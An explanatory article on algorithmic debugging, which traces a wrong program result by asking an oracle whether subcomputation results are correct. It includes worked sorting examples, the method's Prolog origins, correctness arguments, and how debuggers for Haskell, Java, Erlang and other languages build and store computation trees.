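# Algorithmic debugging: finding a faulty computation by asking whether its subresults are correct

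## What algorithmic debugging does

Algorithmic debugging is a method for finding the faulty part of a program that has produced a wrong result. A debugger reruns the failed computation and records it as a tree of smaller computations, each with its inputs and result. It then asks someone who knows what the program should do, usually the programmer, whether particular results are right for their inputs. The answers narrow the search to one step whose result is wrong even though the subresults it used are correct, and the debugger reports the code behind that step. Many authors call the method declarative debugging or declarative diagnosis.

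### Why a wrong result does not show where the fault is

A program consists mostly of routines that call other routines and rely on their results. A routine that averages exam marks will return a wrong average if an earlier routine recorded a mark of 70 as 700, even though the averaging itself is correct. Andreas Zeller's *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (2003) describes the general pattern. A programmer leaves a defect in the code. When the program executes the defect, part of the program's state may become wrong, which Zeller calls an infection. Later steps compute further wrong values from the infected ones, until somebody notices a failure. By then, many steps may have produced wrong output, although nearly all of them processed their input correctly.

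An incorrect result at some step does not imply a bug in that step's code, because a subcomputation may have introduced the error. *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (Caballero, Riesco and Silva, 2017) describes this difficulty with the programmers' phrase "garbage in, garbage out". The fault can be located by also checking the results that the step relied on. If those are all correct and the step's own result is wrong, the error arose in that step.

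### Trees, oracles and buggy nodes

The record of the run is the *computation tree*. Each *node* stands for one subcomputation, typically one call of one routine, and holds the inputs, the result and a link to the code that did the work. A node's children are the subcomputations it called on directly. The root is the whole run, and its result is the *symptom*, the unexpected output that started the session. (Other names in the literature are execution tree, debugging tree and, for logic programs, proof tree.)

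The *oracle* is whoever or whatever judges whether a node's result is correct. The standard is the *intended interpretation*, the set of all possible computations with the results they should have. Nobody writes this set out. For a sorting routine, it would be an infinite table pairing every possible list with its ordered version. The method requires only that the oracle recognise whether a given entry is right or wrong, which a programmer who knows what the routine is for can do.

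A node is *valid* if its result agrees with the intended interpretation and *invalid* if it disagrees. Validity depends on whether the result is correct for the inputs the node received. The averaging routine above is valid despite its absurd output, because it returned the true average of the marks it received. A *buggy node* is an invalid node whose children are all valid. An invalid node with no children is also buggy, since no subcomputation could have caused the error.

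The method began with logic programs, for which the definition is short. A logic program consists of rules of the form "H holds if B₁, …, Bₖ all hold", and its intended interpretation is the set M of statements that should be true. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which uses a language model as the oracle, restates the definition: a use of the rule H ← B₁, …, Bₖ is faulty when every Bᵢ is in M and H is not. Here H is the node and the Bᵢ are its children.

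### The question loop

The survey by Caballero and colleagues gives the procedure in a form that shrinks the tree after every answer:

1. Rerun the failed computation and build its tree.
2. Mark the root invalid, since its result is the symptom.
3. Pick a node that has no mark yet and ask the oracle whether its result is right for its inputs.
4. If the node is valid, remove it together with everything beneath it.
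5. If the node is invalid, keep it and everything beneath it, and discard the rest of the tree.
6. Go back to picking a node, unless only one remains. That one is the buggy node, and the debugger reports its code.

The loop must stop because the tree is finite and every answer makes it smaller. The last node is always buggy, which can be proved briefly. Researchers have studied separately how to choose which node to ask about. Each session finds one buggy node. The programmer then repairs the code, reruns the program and starts another session if something is still wrong.

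### A session on a sorting program

Silva (2011), in *A Survey on Algorithmic Debugging Strategies*, illustrates the loop with insertion sort. To sort a list, the program sets the first element aside, sorts the rest, and then inserts the first element where it belongs. Silva's program is in the language Haskell; a Python equivalent looks like this:

```
def main():
    return sort([2, 1, 3])

def sort(items):
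    if items == []:
        return []
    return insert(items[0], sort(items[1:]))

def insert(x, items):
    if items == []:
        return [x]
    if x >= items[0]:
        return [x] + items
    return [items[0]] + insert(x, items[1:])
```

The programmer wants ascending order, `[1, 2, 3]`, and gets `[3, 2, 1]`. The run produces a tree of ten nodes:

```
main() = [3, 2, 1]
└─ sort([2, 1, 3]) = [3, 2, 1]
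   ├─ sort([1, 3]) = [3, 1]
   │  ├─ sort([3]) = [3]
   │  │  ├─ sort([]) = []
   │  │  └─ insert(3, []) = [3]
   │  └─ insert(1, [3]) = [3, 1]
   │     └─ insert(1, []) = [1]
   └─ insert(2, [3, 1]) = [3, 2, 1]
      └─ insert(2, [1]) = [2, 1]
```

Silva's printed tree mistakenly shows `[2, 3, 1]` as the sorted list, but the code returns `[3, 2, 1]`. The error doesn't change the answers. The session takes six questions.

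1. Should `main()` return `[3, 2, 1]`? No. This is the symptom, so the answer rules nothing out and all ten nodes remain. Debuggers often skip the question and assume the answer, as the loop above does.
2. Should `sort([2, 1, 3])` return `[3, 2, 1]`? No. That rules out `main`, which only passed along what it received. Nine nodes remain.
3. Should `sort([1, 3])` return `[3, 1]`? No. The debugger keeps this call and the five nodes beneath it. It discards the outer call of `sort` and the whole business of inserting 2, because those steps worked from a list that was already in the wrong order.
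4. Should `sort([3])` return `[3]`? Yes. The call goes, and so do the two nodes beneath it, without anybody having to look at them. Three nodes remain: `sort([1, 3])`, `insert(1, [3])` and `insert(1, [])`.
5. Should `insert(1, [3])` return `[3, 1]`? No, it should return `[1, 3]`. This rules out `sort([1, 3])`, which got a bad result from `insert` and handed it on. Two nodes remain.
6. Should `insert(1, [])` return `[1]`? Yes. That leaves `insert(1, [3])` alone in the tree.

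The call `insert(1, [3])` received a sorted list and its only subcomputation was correct, but its result was wrong. The debugger reports the part of `insert` that handles non-empty lists, where the programmer finds that the comparison `x >= items[0]` should be `x <= items[0]`.

The person could answer all six questions without looking at the code. They judged only results, such as whether putting 1 into the list `[3]` should give `[3, 1]`, which doesn't require knowing Python or Haskell. In *On Feasibility of Declarative Diagnosis*, Drabent (2023) describes it as an important feature of the method that the user can locate the error without reading the program or following the order in which it was executed. Someone has to read the code only to fix the error.

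The person does have to know what each routine is for, because the tree doesn't contain that information. If the programmer had wanted descending order, `[3, 2, 1]` would be the right output, all ten nodes would be valid, and the same code would have no bug.

That knowledge can have gaps. One of the discarded nodes is `insert(2, [3, 1]) = [3, 2, 1]`. The programmer designed `insert` only for lists already in ascending order, and `[3, 1]` is not, so there may be no right answer about whether this result is correct. Drabent uses insertion into this same list to argue that programmers often cannot answer the questions put to an oracle, and thinks this may be the main reason the method has not caught on in practice. Here the debugger never asked about the node because the answer about `sort([1, 3])` had already removed it, but a debugger that chose its questions in a different order could have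 asked.

A discarded node can also be buggy. One of the nodes discarded with the insertion of 2 is `insert(2, [1]) = [2, 1]`, which is invalid and has no children, so it is a second buggy node. It comes from the same reversed comparison. Caballero and colleagues note that different buggy nodes often correspond to a single bug, which is one reason debuggers usually stop at the first they find. The other reason is that the person answering has limited patience for questions.

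### Where the method came from

Ehud Shapiro developed the method as a doctoral student at Yale University. He presented it in *Algorithmic Program Diagnosis* (1982) at POPL, a programming languages conference. His thesis followed later that year, and MIT Press published it as *Algorithmic Program Debugging* (1983).

Shapiro developed algorithmic debugging for Prolog, a language in which the programmer states logical rules and the system works out answers from them. This lets programmers think about what should be true and mostly ignore how the machine gets there. Ordinary debugging requires them to follow the machine's steps, but they can answer Shapiro's questions by considering what should be true. Prolog also suits the method technically, because an answer is the conclusion of a proof, and the proof already has the shape of a tree.

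Caballero and colleagues work through an example from the 1982 paper, a faulty quicksort. Quicksort takes the first element of a list, splits the others into those larger than it and those not, sorts both groups and joins the pieces. In the faulty program, the rule that puts an element in the larger group does not check that the element is larger. Given `[2, 1]`, the program puts 1 among the elements larger than 2 and returns `[2, 1]` unchanged. The root is marked invalid from the start, and finding the fault then takes two questions. The first is whether splitting `[1]` around 2 should put 1 in the larger group. It should not, so that node is invalid. The second is whether splitting an empty list should give two empty lists. It should, so the invalid node's only child is valid and the splitting rule is at fault.

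A Prolog query can have several answers, so a program can return an answer it should not (a *wrong result*) or omit one it should return (a *missing result*). Shapiro gave procedures for both. Other researchers later extended the method to functional, imperative and object-oriented languages, where a node is usually a function or method call, as in the sorting example.

### How it differs from other ways of finding a fault

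The manual for the GNU debugger GDB describes stepping through code as executing one source line or one machine instruction at a time. The programmer must decide where to look and work out from the code what ought to happen there. Backward program slicing, the form used in *Program Slicing in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), finds the statements that could have affected a chosen value, but does not check whether any intermediate value is correct. Zeller's *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* applies delta debugging to inputs, code changes and executed statements. The method reruns the program on subsets of these until every remaining element matters to the failure. It therefore needs a test that detects the failure, whereas algorithmic debugging needs an oracle for the intermediate steps.

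The methods can complement each other. Delta debugging would cut the sorting program's input from `[2, 1, 3]` to a pair such as `[1, 3]`, which still comes out in the wrong order, while any single-element list sorts correctly. It would not identify the faulty routine. But Insa and Silva (2011), in *Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)*, run a session on the same reversed comparison with `[1, 3]` as the input and reach the faulty rule in four questions instead of six.

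## Why the search ends at a faulty step, and what that proves

The question loop always ends at a buggy node if the tree is finite, its root is invalid and the oracle answers correctly. The proof uses only the shape of the tree and the marks on its nodes, so it holds for every programming language. Showing that the code behind a buggy node is wrong requires a separate argument, which depends on the language.

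### Every invalid node leads to a buggy one

A node is buggy if it is invalid and has no invalid children, either because all its children are valid or because it has none. The search can start at any invalid node in a finite tree. If any of that node's children is invalid, the search moves to one that is and repeats the check there. Each move goes down one level, so the search must eventually stop, and it can stop only at a buggy node.

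In the sorting example, such a walk goes from `main()` through `sort([2, 1, 3])` and `sort([1, 3])` to `insert(1, [3])`. When a node has several invalid children, the choice among them can change which buggy node the walk reaches, but it always reaches one. Caballero and colleagues call this guarantee weak completeness because the walk is certain to find at least one buggy node, but not necessarily all of them.

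### Why the debugger can safely discard nodes

A debugger usually jumps around the tree and discards large parts of it. In doing so, it might discard every buggy node or make a node that isn't buggy look buggy.

Suppose the oracle calls a node invalid, and the debugger keeps only the subtree rooted at that node. Since the root is invalid, the walk described above finds a buggy node in the subtree. Any node that is buggy in the subtree is also buggy in the full tree, because every node in the subtree keeps all its children.

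If the oracle calls a node valid, the debugger removes it and everything beneath it. The invalid root remains, so the smaller tree still contains a buggy node. Among the remaining nodes, only the removed node's parent has lost a child. Among a parent's children, only invalid ones affect whether it is buggy, so losing a valid child doesn't change its status.

Removing an invalid node can make the debugger report the wrong function. If the oracle mistakenly judged `insert(1, [3]) = [3, 1]` correct, the debugger would remove that call. `sort([1, 3])` would then have a wrong result and only a valid child, so the debugger would report `sort` as faulty even though its code is correct.

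Every answer removes at least one node, because a "yes" removes the node asked about and a "no" removes at least the old root. A tree of n nodes therefore needs at most n − 1 questions once the root is marked invalid. The last node left is invalid and has no children, so it is buggy in the shrunken tree. It was also buggy in the original tree, because no cut can make a node buggy that wasn't already.

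### From a buggy node to faulty code

This proof does not refer to a program, so Caballero and colleagues assume that a buggy node comes from incorrect code. The designers of each debugger have to prove this assumption for their language, or at least justify it if the language is too complicated for a proof.

When a Prolog program gives a wrong result, a buggy node and its children represent one use of a rule, or *clause*, in which the conditions are true but the conclusion is false. A correct clause cannot derive a falsehood from truths, so this clause must be wrong. Maeji and Kanamori (1988), in *Top-down Zooming Diagnosis of Logic Programs*, call such a use a wrong clause instance.

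A similar argument works for a function that turns correct subresults into a wrong result, but only if the node shows everything that influenced the result. Suppose a routine rounds prices to the number of decimal places held in a shared setting, and another routine has wrongly changed that setting from 2 to 0. The node `round_price(3.49) = 3` looks invalid and has no children, so it counts as buggy, although the rounding code is fine. If the node also showed the setting, the oracle could see that 3 is the right result for zero decimal places. This is why a debugger for a language with shared variables has to record their values.

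Lee Naish's *A Declarative Debugging Scheme* (1997) turns this division of labour into a general design. It defines a debugger with a single Prolog clause that looks for an erroneous node with no erroneous children. The clause relies on two other definitions, one that gives a node's children and one that determines whether a node is erroneous. To adapt the debugger to another language or another kind of failure, a designer changes these two definitions and keeps the search. Naish gives examples for functional, relational and object-oriented languages.

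Naish's later version of the scheme, in *A three-valued declarative debugging scheme*, adds a third mark, *inadmissible*, for calls that should never have happened, such as inserting 2 into the unsorted list `[3, 1]`. The debugger for Mercury, a language that combines logic and functional programming, uses this scheme and defines a bug as a false assertion about a call whose children are all correct or inadmissible. The code for such a call is still at fault, because it either combined correct results wrongly or made a call it should not have made.

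### Wrong results and missing results

A program handles a Prolog query correctly when it returns exactly the set of answers it should. A wrong result is an extra answer, and a missing result is an answer the program should have returned but didn't.

The faulty quicksort from Shapiro's 1982 paper shows how a debugger reports a wrong result. Caballero and colleagues print these clauses for splitting a non-empty list around a value Y (`=<` is Prolog's "less than or equal to"):

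```
partition([X|L], Y, L1, [X|L2]) :- partition(L, Y, L1, L2).
partition([X|L], Y, [X|L1], L2) :- X =< Y, partition(L, Y, L1, L2).
```

The notation `[X|L]` means a list whose first element is X and whose remainder is L, and `:-` means "if". The clause on the first line, which puts X in the group of larger elements, is the one that lacks its check. For the input `[2, 1]`, the top of the tree looks like this:

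```
qsort([2,1], [2,1])                invalid
├─ partition([1], 2, [], [1])      invalid: the buggy node
│  └─ partition([], 2, [], [])     valid
├─ qsort([], [])                   valid
├─ qsort([1], [1])                 valid, with four valid children
└─ append([], [2,1], [2,1])        valid
```

After its two questions, the debugger reports the clause together with the use that went wrong:

```
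partition([1], 2, [], [1]) :- partition([], 2, [], []).
```

The condition after `:-` is true and the conclusion before it is false. Adding the condition `X > Y` to the clause repairs it.

Caballero and colleagues also use this program to show that one fault can cause both a wrong answer, `[2, 1]`, and a missing correct answer, `[1, 2]`. But `[1, 2]` is missing only if the program stops at its first answer. If the user asks Prolog for another answer, the other `partition` clause, which still works, puts 1 in the correct group, and the program returns `[1, 2]` as well.

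A different faulty quicksort, from Maeji and Kanamori, does have both failures. Its `append` routine, which joins two lists, returns an empty list whenever the first list is empty. When the program sorts `[2, 1]`, it returns only `[]`, which is wrong, and misses the correct answer, `[1, 2]`. The same clause causes both failures. Caballero and colleagues recommend reporting only the wrong result in such cases, because the debugging session is then usually simpler.

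Wrong results are simpler than missing ones because the oracle has to judge only one answer, rather than whether a whole set of answers is complete. Maeji and Kanamori's debugger asks "Is some instance of A false?" about an answer A, and "Is some other instance of A true?" about a query A. For a program that lists the orderings of five items, the oracle must know whether all 120 are there to answer the second question.

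The fault can also be a missing clause. Another of Maeji and Kanamori's programs should list every ordering of `[2, 1]`, but returns only `[2, 1]`. Its `insert` routine can place an element at the front of a list, but lacks the clause that would place it further along. The debugger traces the failure to inserting 2 into `[1]`, which should give `[1, 2]` as well as `[2, 1]`. Because none of the existing clauses is wrong, the debugger reports that `insert` is incomplete.

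The search for such a gap is the same kind of walk as before. It starts at a statement that should be true but that the program cannot prove. If no clause could derive the statement from true conditions, the gap is at that statement, which Maeji and Kanamori call an *uncovered atom*. Otherwise, some clause could derive it from true conditions, at least one of which the program must have failed to prove. The search moves to that condition and repeats. Maeji and Kanamori prove that, if every run of a program finishes, the program is incorrect exactly when it has a wrong clause instance or an uncovered atom.

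In programs that use negation, a missing result can cause a wrong one, or the reverse. If a library program lists readers who have *no* overdue books, and its search for overdue books misses one, the reader who has that book wrongly appears on the list. *Missing answers and negation* describes how a debugger can trace such a failure by combining the trees for wrong and missing results.

### Shapiro's three procedures

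Shapiro gave a separate procedure for wrong results, for missing results and for programs that never finish.

The procedure for wrong results works from the bottom of the tree upwards and checks a node with the oracle only after checking all its children. The first invalid node it finds must be buggy, because the oracle has already approved everything beneath it. Maeji and Kanamori point out that the bottom-up order isn't required, and the logician John Lloyd later gave a version that starts at the top.

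The procedure for missing results asks more of the oracle, who has to supply correct subresults. Consider the insertion sort with the reversed comparison, rewritten in Prolog, and ask why it does not return `[1, 2, 3]` for `[2, 1, 3]`:

1. The debugger asks which subresults would lead to `[1, 2, 3]`. The programmer replies that sorting `[1, 3]` should give `[1, 3]`, and inserting 2 into that should give `[1, 2, 3]`. The program cannot produce `[1, 3]` from `[1, 3]`, so the search moves there.
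2. The debugger asks the same about sorting `[1, 3]`. The programmer replies that sorting `[3]` should give `[3]`, and inserting 1 into that should give `[1, 3]`. The program can do the sorting but not the insertion.
3. The debugger asks whether the conditions of any `insert` clause allow 1 to go in front of 3. They do not, because the clause that puts an element at the front requires 1 to be at least 3. The missing result is `insert(1, [3]) = [1, 3]`.

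Maeji and Kanamori's debugger avoids asking for subresults by going through the answers the program found, so the programmer only has to reply "yes" or "no". This can take longer. In one of their examples, a sorting program generates every ordering of `[2, 3, 1]` but lacks the routine that recognises the sorted one. Finding the missing routine takes 13 yes-or-no questions, but only four questions if one asks the programmer to write down the correct answer, `[1, 2, 3]`. Maeji and Kanamori were not sure which approach is less work in general, and thought it depended on the program.

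No general test can determine whether a Prolog program will finish, so the debugger handles non-termination by limiting how deeply calls may nest. If a run exceeds the limit, the debugger stops it and keeps the list of calls that were still open. Suppose `insert` swaps the new element with the first element of the list whenever it calls itself. Inserting 2 into `[2]` then requires inserting 2 into `[2]` again, forever. With a limit of six, sorting `[2, 2]` leaves one open call to `sort` and five identical calls to `insert`. The repetition proves that the program will never finish. If the inputs grow from call to call instead, there may be a bug, or the computation may just need a larger limit, and deciding which requires knowledge of the program.

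Caballero and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no algorithmic debugging technique that deals with non-termination. They suggested that a debugger should at least let the user stop the run and examine the part of the tree built so far. Their claim is accurate about the search for a buggy node, although taken literally it leaves out Shapiro's procedure, which also stops the run and examines what is left. An unfinished call has no result, so the oracle cannot judge it valid or invalid, and the proof has no invalid root to start from. The search can still start from any finished call in the partial tree that has a wrong result.

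### When missing results depend on each other

Datalog is a database query language based on Prolog. It works out every fact that follows from its rules and then stops, so some queries that would run forever in Prolog finish normally. Caballero and colleagues give a two-rule example:

```
p(V) :- q(V).
q(V) :- p(V).
```

Suppose both `p(a)` and `q(a)` should be true. In Prolog, a query about `p` would lead to `q`, then back to `p`, without end. Datalog returns an empty set, because no rule establishes either fact without the other.

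The walk used for missing results never reaches the fault. A rule could derive `p(a)` from `q(a)`, which should be true, so the walk moves to `q(a)`. Another rule could derive `q(a)` from `p(a)`, so the walk moves back to `p(a)`. Neither fact is uncovered on its own, and the program has no incorrect rule. It lacks a way to establish at least one of the two facts independently.

This could not happen in a tree, where every move goes further down, but Datalog debuggers represent the computation as a graph, in which a path can return to a node it has already visited. In a finite graph, following invalid nodes leads either to a buggy node or into a cycle. Caballero and colleagues define a *buggy circuit* as a closed path of invalid nodes whose other direct neighbours are all valid. They cite a proof that every buggy circuit either contains a node produced by an incorrect rule or identifies a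 set of relations that is incomplete as a whole. Here that set consists of `p` and `q`.

### Faults that a session can miss

Silva uses two small trees to show what a correct session can leave undiscovered. Each tree shows one routine calling `g` twice, and every routine changes a shared variable x:

```
f: x goes from 1 to 4       should end at 2
├─ g: x goes from 1 to 3    should end at 4
└─ g: x goes from 3 to 4    should end at 3

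h: x goes from 1 to 4       correct
├─ g: x goes from 1 to 3    should end at 4
└─ g: x goes from 3 to 4    should end at 3
```

In the tree for `f`, both calls to `g` are buggy, so the debugger will report `g` whichever it finds first. The report is correct, but `g` need not have caused the symptom. If `g` were repaired, the first call would take x from 1 to 4 and the second would leave it at 4. If `f` does nothing except call `g` twice, it would still end at 4 instead of 2. The programmer would have to run the program again and start another session, in which both calls to `g` would be valid and the debugger would report `f`.

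In the tree for `h`, the two errors cancel out. The first call leaves x too low, and the second raises x when it should have left it unchanged. The result of `h` is correct, so the oracle calls it valid, and the debugger removes both faulty calls from the search. There is always a buggy node at or beneath an invalid node, but the code beneath a valid node can still be wrong.

Removing `h` is still safe in a larger tree with an invalid root, because the proof guarantees that another buggy node remains. If `h` were the whole program, nobody would notice a symptom or start a session. Cancelling errors can also make a good repair look bad. If one routine mistakenly doubles a price and another halves it, the final price is correct, and fixing only one of them makes it wrong.

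## How the computation tree is built

To build a computation tree, a debugger needs the result of each step, the code that produced it, and the other steps it depended on, which become its children. Caballero and colleagues give these as the requirements for any language.

All three were easy to find in the sorting program, where each call returned a list and made at most two other calls. They are harder to find in other programs. A program in a lazy language may never finish computing a result, a Pascal routine may change variables that do not appear in its result, and an Erlang process may run for months without returning anything.

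### Logic programs

When Prolog returns a wrong result, the tree is the proof of that result, and the code responsible for each node is the clause Prolog used there. When a result is missing, each node has to hold all the answers to a call. The code responsible for a node is then the whole routine, and the node's children come from every clause Prolog used.

The standard Prolog debugger does not show this tree. In *The Prolog debugger and declarative programming* (2019), Drabent describes how a user can reconstruct it by hand. Starting from a wrong answer, the user returns to the call that produced it, collects the answers of the calls one level down, picks a wrong one and repeats.

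Algorithmic debuggers automate this with a *meta-interpreter*, a Prolog program that runs other Prolog programs. A basic one needs only three rules:

```
prove(true, []).
prove((A, B), Trees) :-
    prove(A, T1), prove(B, T2), append(T1, T2, Trees).
prove(A, [node(A, Children)]) :-
    A \= true, A \= (_, _),
    clause(A, Body), prove(Body, Children).
```

The first rule covers the case where nothing is left to prove. The second proves two conditions in turn and joins their trees. The third looks up a clause whose conclusion matches A, proves its conditions, and stores A in a node with their trees as its children. Prolog fills in the variables in A along the way, so the finished node holds the answer. If a clause fails, Prolog goes back and discards whatever it had built there, which leaves only the steps of the successful proof. (A usable version also needs a rule for built-in operations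 such as comparing numbers.)

Qiu and colleagues still build their trees this way. Their nodes have the form `node(Type, InputSnapshot, OutputSnapshot, Children)`, which stores a call's input separately from its output.

*Designing Walrus* (2025) describes another way to record the execution of a logic program. The Walrus system appends each event to a single log, labels it with its position in the execution, and later uses the labels to build a tree. An algorithmic debugger could not use this tree as it is, because the branches represent alternative choices in the search rather than subcomputations.

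### Lazy functional programs

In a functional program, a node is a function call and its children are the calls in the function's body. A function returns at most one result, so a debugger can treat a failed call as one that returned the value "error" and does not need a separate tree for missing results.

The arguments of a call often contain other calls. The debugger replaces these with their values, so that the oracle sees `insert(2, [3, 1])` and not `insert(2, sort([1, 3]))`. This is difficult in a lazy language such as Haskell, which computes a value only when something needs it, and then only as much of it as necessary. Caballero and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program like this one, here with ordinary numerals:

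```
main = take 2 (from 0)

from n = n : from n

take 0 list   = []
take n []     = []
take n (x:xs) = x : take (n-1) xs
```

The notation `x : xs` means a list whose first element is x and whose remainder is xs. `from n` should return the endless list n, n+1, n+2 and so on, and `take` should return the first few elements of a list. The programmer wrote `from n` where the second line needed `from (n+1)`, so the program returns `[0, 0]` instead of `[0, 1]`. Its tree looks like this:

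```
main = [0, 0]                        invalid
├─ from 0 = 0 : 0 : ?                invalid: the buggy node
│  └─ from 0 = 0 : ?                 valid
└─ take 2 (0 : 0 : ?) = [0, 0]       valid
   └─ take 1 (0 : ?) = [0]           valid
      └─ take 0 ? = []               valid
```

A question mark stands for a part of a value that the program never computed. The debugger cannot remove the question marks by computing the rest, because the list is infinite.

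The oracle has to read the question mark differently on each side of the equals sign. On the right, it means "something", so for `from 0 = 0 : 0 : ?` the oracle judges whether `from 0` should return a list that starts with 0, 0 and continues in some way. The answer is no, because the second element should be 1. On the left, the question mark means "anything", so for `take 1 (0 : ?) = [0]` the oracle judges whether `take 1` should return `[0]` for every list that starts with 0. The answer is yes.

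Nilsson and Sparud introduced this structure in 1997 as the *evaluation dependence tree*. It also hides the order of evaluation. At run time, `take` triggers evaluation of `from` each time it needs another element, but `from 0` appears directly under `main` in the tree because the programmer wrote that call in `main`.

Functional programs also pass functions to other functions, and a debugger cannot simply print a function as it would a number. If it prints the expression that produced the function, the oracle may face a question like this one from the survey:

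```
allOddC (allOddC id (Leaf 5)) (Leaf 7) True = False?
```

The part in the first brackets is itself a function, and such expressions can nest to any depth. Later debuggers show a function as a *finite map*, a table of the arguments it received during the run and the results it returned. If a program uses `map` to add 3 to every element of `[1, 2]`, the debugger displays the node as `map {1 → 4, 2 → 5} [1, 2] = [4, 5]`. The oracle can check this without knowing where the function came from.

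Finite maps also change the shape of the tree. If the table contained the wrong entry `2 → 6`, `[4, 6]` would be the correct result for `map`. The faulty addition therefore has to go beneath the routine that supplied the function, not beneath `map`. Chitil and Davie proved that the method remains correct for these *function dependency trees*.

### Imperative and object-oriented programs

A routine in an imperative language can do more than return a result. Caballero and colleagues give a small Pascal function that changes a variable `b` declared elsewhere:

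```
function f(y: integer): integer;
begin
  b := b + 1;
  f := y * 2;
end;
```

The call `f(2)` returns 4 and also increases `b` by 1, so its node has to record `b` too, like the shared setting in the price-rounding example. In 1990, Kamkar, Shahmehri and Fritzson proposed rewriting the program so that such variables become extra parameters:

```
function f(y: integer; var b: integer): integer;
```

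`var` lets the function change `b` for its caller. Every call to `f` must now also pass `b`, and the node can show the value of `b` before and after the call, as in `f(2) {b → 2} = 4 {b → 3}`. The debugger displays `b` apart from the ordinary arguments because the programmer didn't write it as an argument.

Object-oriented programs need the same treatment for the state of objects. Coeurjoly Lechuga (2022), in *DDC*, a master's thesis on a C++ debugger of that name, gives the example of a method that moves a car:

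```
Car::move(10, 5) returned true
   object before:            x = 0, y = 0
   object after:             x = 10, y = 5
   global variables before:  number_of_cars = 1
   global variables after:   number_of_cars = 1
```

DDC also shows the final values of any arguments the method could have changed. Large objects make these nodes long, and a node would be endless if the debugger tried to print everything in an object that refers to itself.

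Loops raise a different problem. If a routine consists of one long loop, the whole loop belongs to a single node, and a report that the routine is buggy leaves most of the search to the programmer. Shahmehri and Fritzson therefore converted each loop into a function that performs one iteration and then calls itself for the rest. Each iteration becomes a node, so the debugger can point to the one that went wrong. But a loop that runs 10,000 times adds a chain of 10,000 nodes, and the questions concern functions that the programmer did not write. (Other transformations reshape a finished tree to save questions.)

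### Databases and concurrent processes

DES, a debugger for the query languages Datalog and SQL, works on SQL *views*, which are stored queries that other queries can use like tables. Each node holds the rows a view returned. The responsible code is the view's definition, and the node's children are the views and tables the definition reads. A view can return thousands of rows, so DES tries to show the user as few as possible.

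Erlang programs consist of processes that send each other messages. Caballero, Martin-Martin and colleagues (2019) explain in *A core Erlang semantics for declarative debugging* that one node per function call does not work well for these programs, because a server may never return, another process may wait for a message that never arrives, and a single call may handle hundreds of messages. One node per elementary step would produce too many questions, each about a tiny fragment of the run. Their debugger, EDD, uses steps of intermediate size, each ending when a process finishes or has to wait for a message. The oracle judges the point the process reached, the messages it sent and the processes it started. If a process is stuck, EDD asks whether the user expected a deadlock.

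One example program computes the Fibonacci number for 2, which is 1. The main process starts two helper processes to compute the numbers for 0 and 1, waits for their replies and adds them. A mistake makes the `add` routine multiply, so the result is 0. The tree has a node for the main process up to its first wait, one for each helper process, and one for each reply that the main process receives. The second reply leads to the call `add(0, 1) = 0`, which is the buggy node.

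### How debuggers record a run

Building the tree means running the program again while something records its calls. One approach is to rewrite the program so that every function returns its tree together with its result. The `sort` function from the sorting example would become:

```
def sort(items):
    if items == []:
        return [], Node("sort", items, [], [])
    rest, tree1 = sort(items[1:])
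    result, tree2 = insert(items[0], rest)
    return result, Node("sort", items, result, [tree1, tree2])
```

The last entry in each `Node` is its list of children. Buddha, a debugger for Haskell, rewrites programs in this way. The approach does not depend on a particular compiler, and its designers can state the rewriting rules precisely enough to prove properties of them. But the rewritten program is usually much slower and uses much more memory. In a lazy language, it also needs an operation that checks how much of a value has been computed without computing the rest. Unlike an ordinary Haskell function, this operation can return different results depending on when it runs, which complicates the proofs.

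Other debuggers change or monitor the system that runs the program and leave its source code unchanged. Freja uses a modified Haskell compiler, which makes recording far more efficient but ties the debugger to that compiler. DDJ, a debugger for Java, uses a standard interface that lets one program monitor another running in an ordinary Java virtual machine. Programmers can keep their usual Java system, but Caballero and colleagues report that the interface is slow, as is every debugger built on it.

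DDC combines the GNU debugger GDB with rr, a tool that records a run and can replay it forwards and backwards. The user names the functions that might be at fault, and DDC stops the replay whenever one of them starts or returns. By the time GDB reports a return, it can no longer read the function's variables, so DDC steps backwards into the function to read their final values. The programmer only has to compile the program with debugging information.

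This convenience makes the tree slower to build. DDC took 87 seconds to build the tree for a quicksort of 256 numbers. A version that stored the tree in a database took 50 seconds, and Coeurjoly Lechuga found that about three quarters of the time went into stepping backwards and converting values to text. A debugger can save some of this work by not recording code that the user trusts, such as standard libraries. In DDC's tests, the build time fell when the user named fewer functions to record.

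### Where debuggers keep the tree

Every node holds copies of inputs and results, so the tree for a long run can take up gigabytes. *State of the Practice in Algorithmic Debugging*, a comparison of debuggers released up to 2008, found that memory was a bigger problem than time. It measured the trees that four debuggers built for ten small programs, including quicksort and Fibonacci, with increasing amounts of input. Some were designed to use large data structures. Several debuggers ran out of memory on runs of medium length. Hat, a set of Haskell tools that writes its record to a file, could debug every program in the experiment.

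One remedy is to build the tree on demand. Freja and the Mercury debugger keep only part of it in memory and build more when the search reaches it. This suits algorithmic debugging because the debugger never has to build anything beneath a node that the oracle has judged valid.

A debugger can also keep the tree on disk so that the whole tree doesn't have to fit in memory. DDJ stores it in a database, and Insa and Silva designed a scheme that loads only a cluster of neighbouring nodes into memory at a time. They also let the session start before the tree is complete, with one thread building the tree while another asks questions about the part that already exists.

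B.i.O. (short for "Believe in Oracles"), a debugger for the language Curry, reruns the program for every question instead of storing the tree. Curry is lazy, so the first run writes a file that records how far the program evaluated each subcomputation. Later runs use the file to compute exactly that much straight away, without waiting until something needs the value. B.i.O. therefore needs little memory, but the repeated runs take time.

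The survey by Caballero and colleagues compares 14 debuggers, including these:

| Debugger | Language | First release | Where it keeps the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freja | a subset of Haskell | 1997 | memory, in pieces |
| Hat | Haskell | 2000 | file |
| Buddha | Haskell | 2003 | memory |
| Mercury debugger | Mercury | 2005 | memory, on demand |
| B.i.O. | Curry | 2008 | nowhere |
| DDJ | Java | 2009 | database, on demand |
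| EDD | Erlang | 2013 | memory |
| HDJ | Java | 2013 | database, on demand |

HDJ is a plugin for the Eclipse programming environment that combines algorithmic debugging with ordinary stepping and a history of the run that the programmer can browse forwards and backwards. After the questions have led to a faulty method, the programmer can step through that method in the same window. Caballero and colleagues considered the Java debuggers the most mature of all, but one of the colleagues, Silva, had helped to develop DDJ and HDJ.

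They also concluded that researchers had solved the problem of scale, though this was more true of the techniques than of the tools. Only DDJ, HDJ and DES stored their trees in a database, and according to the survey, only these three could handle industrial programs without running out of memory. Five years later, Coeurjoly Lechuga found newer versions of only four of the 14 tools: Hat, EDD, DES and the Mercury debugger.

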